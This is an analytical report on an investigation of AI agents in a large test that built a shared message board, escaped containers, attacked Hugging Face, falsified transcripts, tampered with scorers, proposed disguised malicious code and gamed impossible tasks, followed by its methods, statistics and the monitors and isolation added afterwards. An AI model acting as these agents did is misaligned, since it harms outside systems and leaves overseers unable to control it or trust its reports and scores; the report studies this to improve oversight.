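METR repeated the check on the larger set with 100 random messages. An analysis agent searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and identified the agent, but not the action, for six more. It could not trace the last one. (A more detailed breakdown of the same sample adds up to 101, so one of its figures must be wrong.)

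Some of the missing actions came between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after a transcript ended, which suggests that the transcript was cut short. Others disappeared when a container reset. METR concludes that the agents in its set produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and that their transcripts record a little over 90 percent of it.

This claim is slightly stronger than the sample supports. If 99 of 100 random messages can be traced to a known agent, the true share could plausibly range from about 95 percent to nearly 100. For exact actions, the range is about 86 to 97 percent. Still, unknown agents can't have written much of the board.

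The check can't detect agents that read the board without posting, because they left no message to trace. OpenAI's search should have found most of them, since the board's address would appear in their transcripts. Both methods could have missed agents that used only other channels.

Agents might also have altered the records. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the computers that ran the repository. METR saw earlier attempts to delete messages, all of which failed, and thinks later changes are unlikely because agents had little reason to make them. The investigators found falsified output in transcripts, but only from small, obvious tests. Skilful falsification would be harder to notice, but if it had happened, they would have expected to find some moderately skilful attempts too.

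### Using a model to search for behaviour

For its twelve searches, METR divided the transcripts into sections short enough for GPT-5.6 Sol to read at once. The model listed any passages in which an agent showed the behaviour METR was searching for, explained them and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. An analysis agent then read the top-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, looked up some of the surrounding text and wrote a summary.

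One search was for agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and it produced the estimate of about 700. Other searches were for joint projects, help for other agents, communication outside the main board, deception and attempts to warn humans.

These searches returned false positives and missed real cases. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which three to six were real. The search for falsified transcripts missed one by PHASEONE10841, and an earlier search for deception had missed this kind of falsification altogether.

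The results also depended on the definition. When the model applied a narrow definition, at least 20 percent of agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50 percent, but they used a looser definition that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. It is hard to say which figure is closer to what a human reader would find without a large sample labelled by people, like the one Wang and colleagues used to check ExploitGym's judges.

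METR also tried to measure how much messages influenced the agents that read them. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the most important messages in each section of a transcript and rated how much each one changed what its reader did. The investigators squared these ratings, so a message rated 5 counted 25 times as much as one rated 1.

The rating comes closer to measuring coordination than a message count does, because an agent can receive hundreds of messages and ignore them all. But it is still a model's guess about cause and effect, because an agent that followed a suggestion might have had the same idea a few minutes later without it.

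These ratings were based on a set of about 110,000 apparently different messages, far more than the board contained, probably because agents had tried and failed to post many of them. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages by project, but it was so poor at distinguishing work on altering transcripts from work on tricking the scorer that METR combined the two. The estimates of each project's share of the board's activity are therefore rough.

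### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action. METR estimated these times from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example because it had asked its computer for the date. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:50 at step 200, METR placed step 140 at 10:20. This assumes every step takes equally long, which isn't true when one step runs a program for an hour.

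To test the method, the investigators hid a known time and estimated it from the times around it. Across about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the right time, 99.8 percent were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off.

The test makes the method look better than it is, because known times tend to occur close together and the test mostly measured those stretches. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times the agents had seen were right to within seconds, and the ten estimated times were right to within minutes.

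The reconstruction is accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents changed projects around noon on 11 July, but it is less useful for deciding which of two agents had an idea first. In one case, it seems to show an agent falsifying its transcript before the board existed, which METR thinks is an error in the reconstruction.

### Which conclusions the limits weaken

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the analysis, had also taken part in the events. METR didn't catch it lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed if it had lied. In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave it a harmless description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents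 on the board had approved it.

This bias is most likely to affect claims about motives, honesty and ethical hesitation, because they depend on how a reader interprets an agent's reasoning. It is also likely to affect claims that a behaviour was rare, because the investigators could only check passages the model had shown them. It doesn't affect the existence of the board, the number of messages or the quotations that people read for themselves. Repeating the searches with another developer's model would help show where GPT-5.6 Sol's account is unusual.

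OpenAI also controlled what METR could publish. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 pieces of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so many of the others appear as paraphrases. OpenAI removed figures for the agents' budgets, the number of agents launched and the frequency of resets, which outside readers would need to calculate how likely an agent was to join the board. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

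METR also acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions. This concern is more likely to have softened the report's tone or emphasis than to have changed its counts.

Nearly all the transcripts come from a single week, which limits what they can show about how long the agents' customs lasted. METR noticed that a later group sent many more signed messages than the first, but it did not investigate because those messages fell outside the period OpenAI had set. One week of one test also can't show how often agents form teams in general.

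A more serious problem for explaining why agents joined is that OpenAI chose the transcripts because the agents had interacted with the board. Even if nearly all of these agents had impossible tasks, that wouldn't suggest that such tasks lead agents to a board unless they were less common among agents that stayed away. The transcripts don't include those agents.

OpenAI found in its records of the whole test that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that its models had never solved. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 213 tasks, including at most 15 of the other 700. On that count, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved.

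That is strong evidence of a connection, but stuck agents also had more time to come across the board. Comparing agents that had worked equally long on solvable and unsolved tasks would show how much of the difference is due to time.

Finally, nobody ran the same agents without a board. This most weakens the claim that the group achieved things a single agent could not, and any claim about scores. Agents used one another's discoveries, but we don't know how many of those discoveries they would have made alone.

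### The missing experiment

To measure how a message board affects scores, testers could give agents the same tasks and budgets with and without one. They should do this separately for solvable and impossible tasks, which makes four conditions. The solvable tasks could have flaws that somebody has already exploited, and testers could make tasks impossible by repairing the flaw without changing the task's description.

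If a task has no permitted solution, an agent can pass it only by breaking the rules, so the pass rate measures successful cheating. On a solvable task, a judge would have to read the transcript to tell whether the agent solved the problem or copied an answer.

Here are some invented results:

| Tasks | Pass rate without a board | Pass rate with a board |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 60% | 66% |
| Impossible | 2% | 30% |

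If half the tasks are impossible, the overall pass rate rises from 31 to 48 percent. Impossible tasks account for 14 of the 17 extra points, and copying may account for some of the other three. A tester who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that communication had made the agents much more capable.

Testers should decide at random which agents get a board, because agents that go looking for one are probably already stuck. They should also use many small boards. If all the agents with a board share the same one, a single lucky discovery could raise the whole group's score, and testers couldn't distinguish the effect of having a board from the effect of that discovery.

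A further condition could give each agent a private board. The July agents used their board to back up notes that a reset would have erased, so the board may have helped them partly by improving their memory. Comparing private and shared boards would isolate what agents gain from one another, as it did in the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues.

The experiment should measure help as well as scores, which testers could do by recording how much of its budget each agent uses on other agents' tasks. It is harder to measure whether helping lowers the helper's own score. In July, recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left, so a low pass rate among volunteers wouldn't show that helping had caused them to fail.

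Testers could avoid this problem by choosing at random which agents see a request for help. Suppose half the agents that see a request help, and the pass rate is 58 percent among agents that see one and 60 percent among those that don't. If seeing a request doesn't affect the agents that don't help, the two-point difference comes entirely from the half that do, so helping lowered the helpers' pass rate by an average of four points.

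The experiment with missing decryption keys by Wang, Alam and colleagues came fairly close to this design, but no agent gave another a key, so it couldn't show how help affects scores. Choudhury and colleagues measured help and its downsides, but the agents that gave help could pass their own tasks.

### Why communication spoils the statistics

Testers usually treat each run as a separate piece of evidence. If a model's true pass rate is 50 percent, 1,200 independent runs will usually give a result within about three points of it. Runs are independent if knowing whether one passed doesn't help you predict whether another did, which is no longer the case when agents share answers, tools or mistakes.

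The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average. For *n* runs it is

*n*_eff = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the results of any two runs. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all the runs always pass or fail together. With *n* = 1,200 and *ρ* = 0.05, the formula gives 1,200/60.95, or about 20.

A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice in any one pair of runs, but 1,200 runs contain over 700,000 pairs. The following figures are illustrative, since neither METR nor OpenAI has published an estimate of *ρ* for the July runs:

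| Correlation (*ρ*) | Effective number of runs out of 1,200 | Margin of error for a 50% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | ±3 points |
| 0.001 | 546 | ±4 points |
| 0.01 | 92 | ±10 points |
| 0.05 | 20 | ±22 points |

Adding more agents to the same board barely raises the effective number of independent runs, which approaches 1/*ρ* as *n* grows. With a correlation of 0.05, it can never exceed 20. Dividing the agents among separate boards raises it far more. If the same 1,200 agents use 40 boards with 30 agents on each, and the correlation within each board is still 0.05, each board is worth about 12 independent runs and the whole test about 490.

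The formula assumes that every pair of runs is equally correlated, which was surely not true in July. Two agents with the same task probably had more similar results than two with different tasks, even if they never communicated, because some tasks are harder than others. Testers can normally account for this similarity by treating all the runs on one task as a group. But the July board linked agents across hundreds of tasks, so grouping by task would not be enough.

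A larger sample also can't correct a pass rate that measures the wrong thing. If agents pass by submitting an answer they calculated from the test's public code, the rate will overstate their hacking ability. The rate can also be too low, because an agent that spends its budget on other agents' projects may fail a task it could have solved alone.

Testers often want to know the chance that a model will solve a task at least once in several attempts. If it passes 10 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If all ten agents follow the same plan from a message board and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10 percent. A tester who assumed those ten attempts were independent would overestimate it by about 55 percentage points.

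Sharing a board also distorts comparisons between groups. OpenAI gave agents different budgets partly to learn how much a model can do when it has longer to work. An agent with a small budget can use the discoveries of one with a large budget, which makes the extra budget look less valuable than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol agents could also benefit from the research model's work, so their scores wouldn't measure GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

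### What OpenAI changed after July

The most direct way to keep runs independent is to remove the places where agents can leave messages. OpenAI took Artifactory out of the system that runs its research containers. The company now requires high-risk code to run in more strongly isolated virtual machines with two separate layers of network restrictions. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services these machines can still reach.

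There is less evidence about how well the new defences work. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack them regularly, and in August it described the first assessments as still in progress. The company had tested and validated the earlier setup before agents broke out of it. Agents also brought back the message board within two days of the July wipe, so a useful test would be to tell agents in separate runs to pass each other a message and count how often they succeed.

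OpenAI also extended its use of monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. It had such monitors before July, but was not running them on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. Staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

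According to OpenAI, this system would have caught the early activity in July and alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the most specific evidence the company offers for any of the changes, but it improved its monitoring after studying the incident, which made the incident easier to catch. We can't tell from this result how many false alarms staff would have had to deal with. The July agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, which a future model might not.

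In June, responders found agents using a message board but let the test continue. The 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly than better detection does, and OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

Other changes are meant to make agents less inclined to cheat or join a group. OpenAI is expanding its use of scorers that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task even when other agents are persuasive.

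This training could remove one of the main reasons that agents looked for a board in July. It could also teach them to give up too easily, since a very hard task can look impossible. Testers would need to give the trained model both impossible and solvable tasks and check that it stops on the impossible ones without abandoning more of the solvable ones. OpenAI's August blog post describes the training but gives no results from such a comparison.

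OpenAI reports its largest improvement from running agents with the instructions and software its customers use. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that this could cut agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task by more than 99 percent. OpenAI credits the set-up for Codex, its coding tool, in the technical report, but credits ChatGPT's set-up in the blog post. A separate model that reviews risky actions before they happen would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the July runs OpenAI tried it on.

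Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough in a test this large. Suppose the new set-up cuts the share of agents that attack outside systems from 5 percent to 0.05 percent. In a test with 20,000 agents, the number of attackers would fall from 1,000 to ten, and a single agent could still share a method with the rest. The experiment also measured attacks, whereas the July agents could post on the main board using only the permissions they needed to install software.
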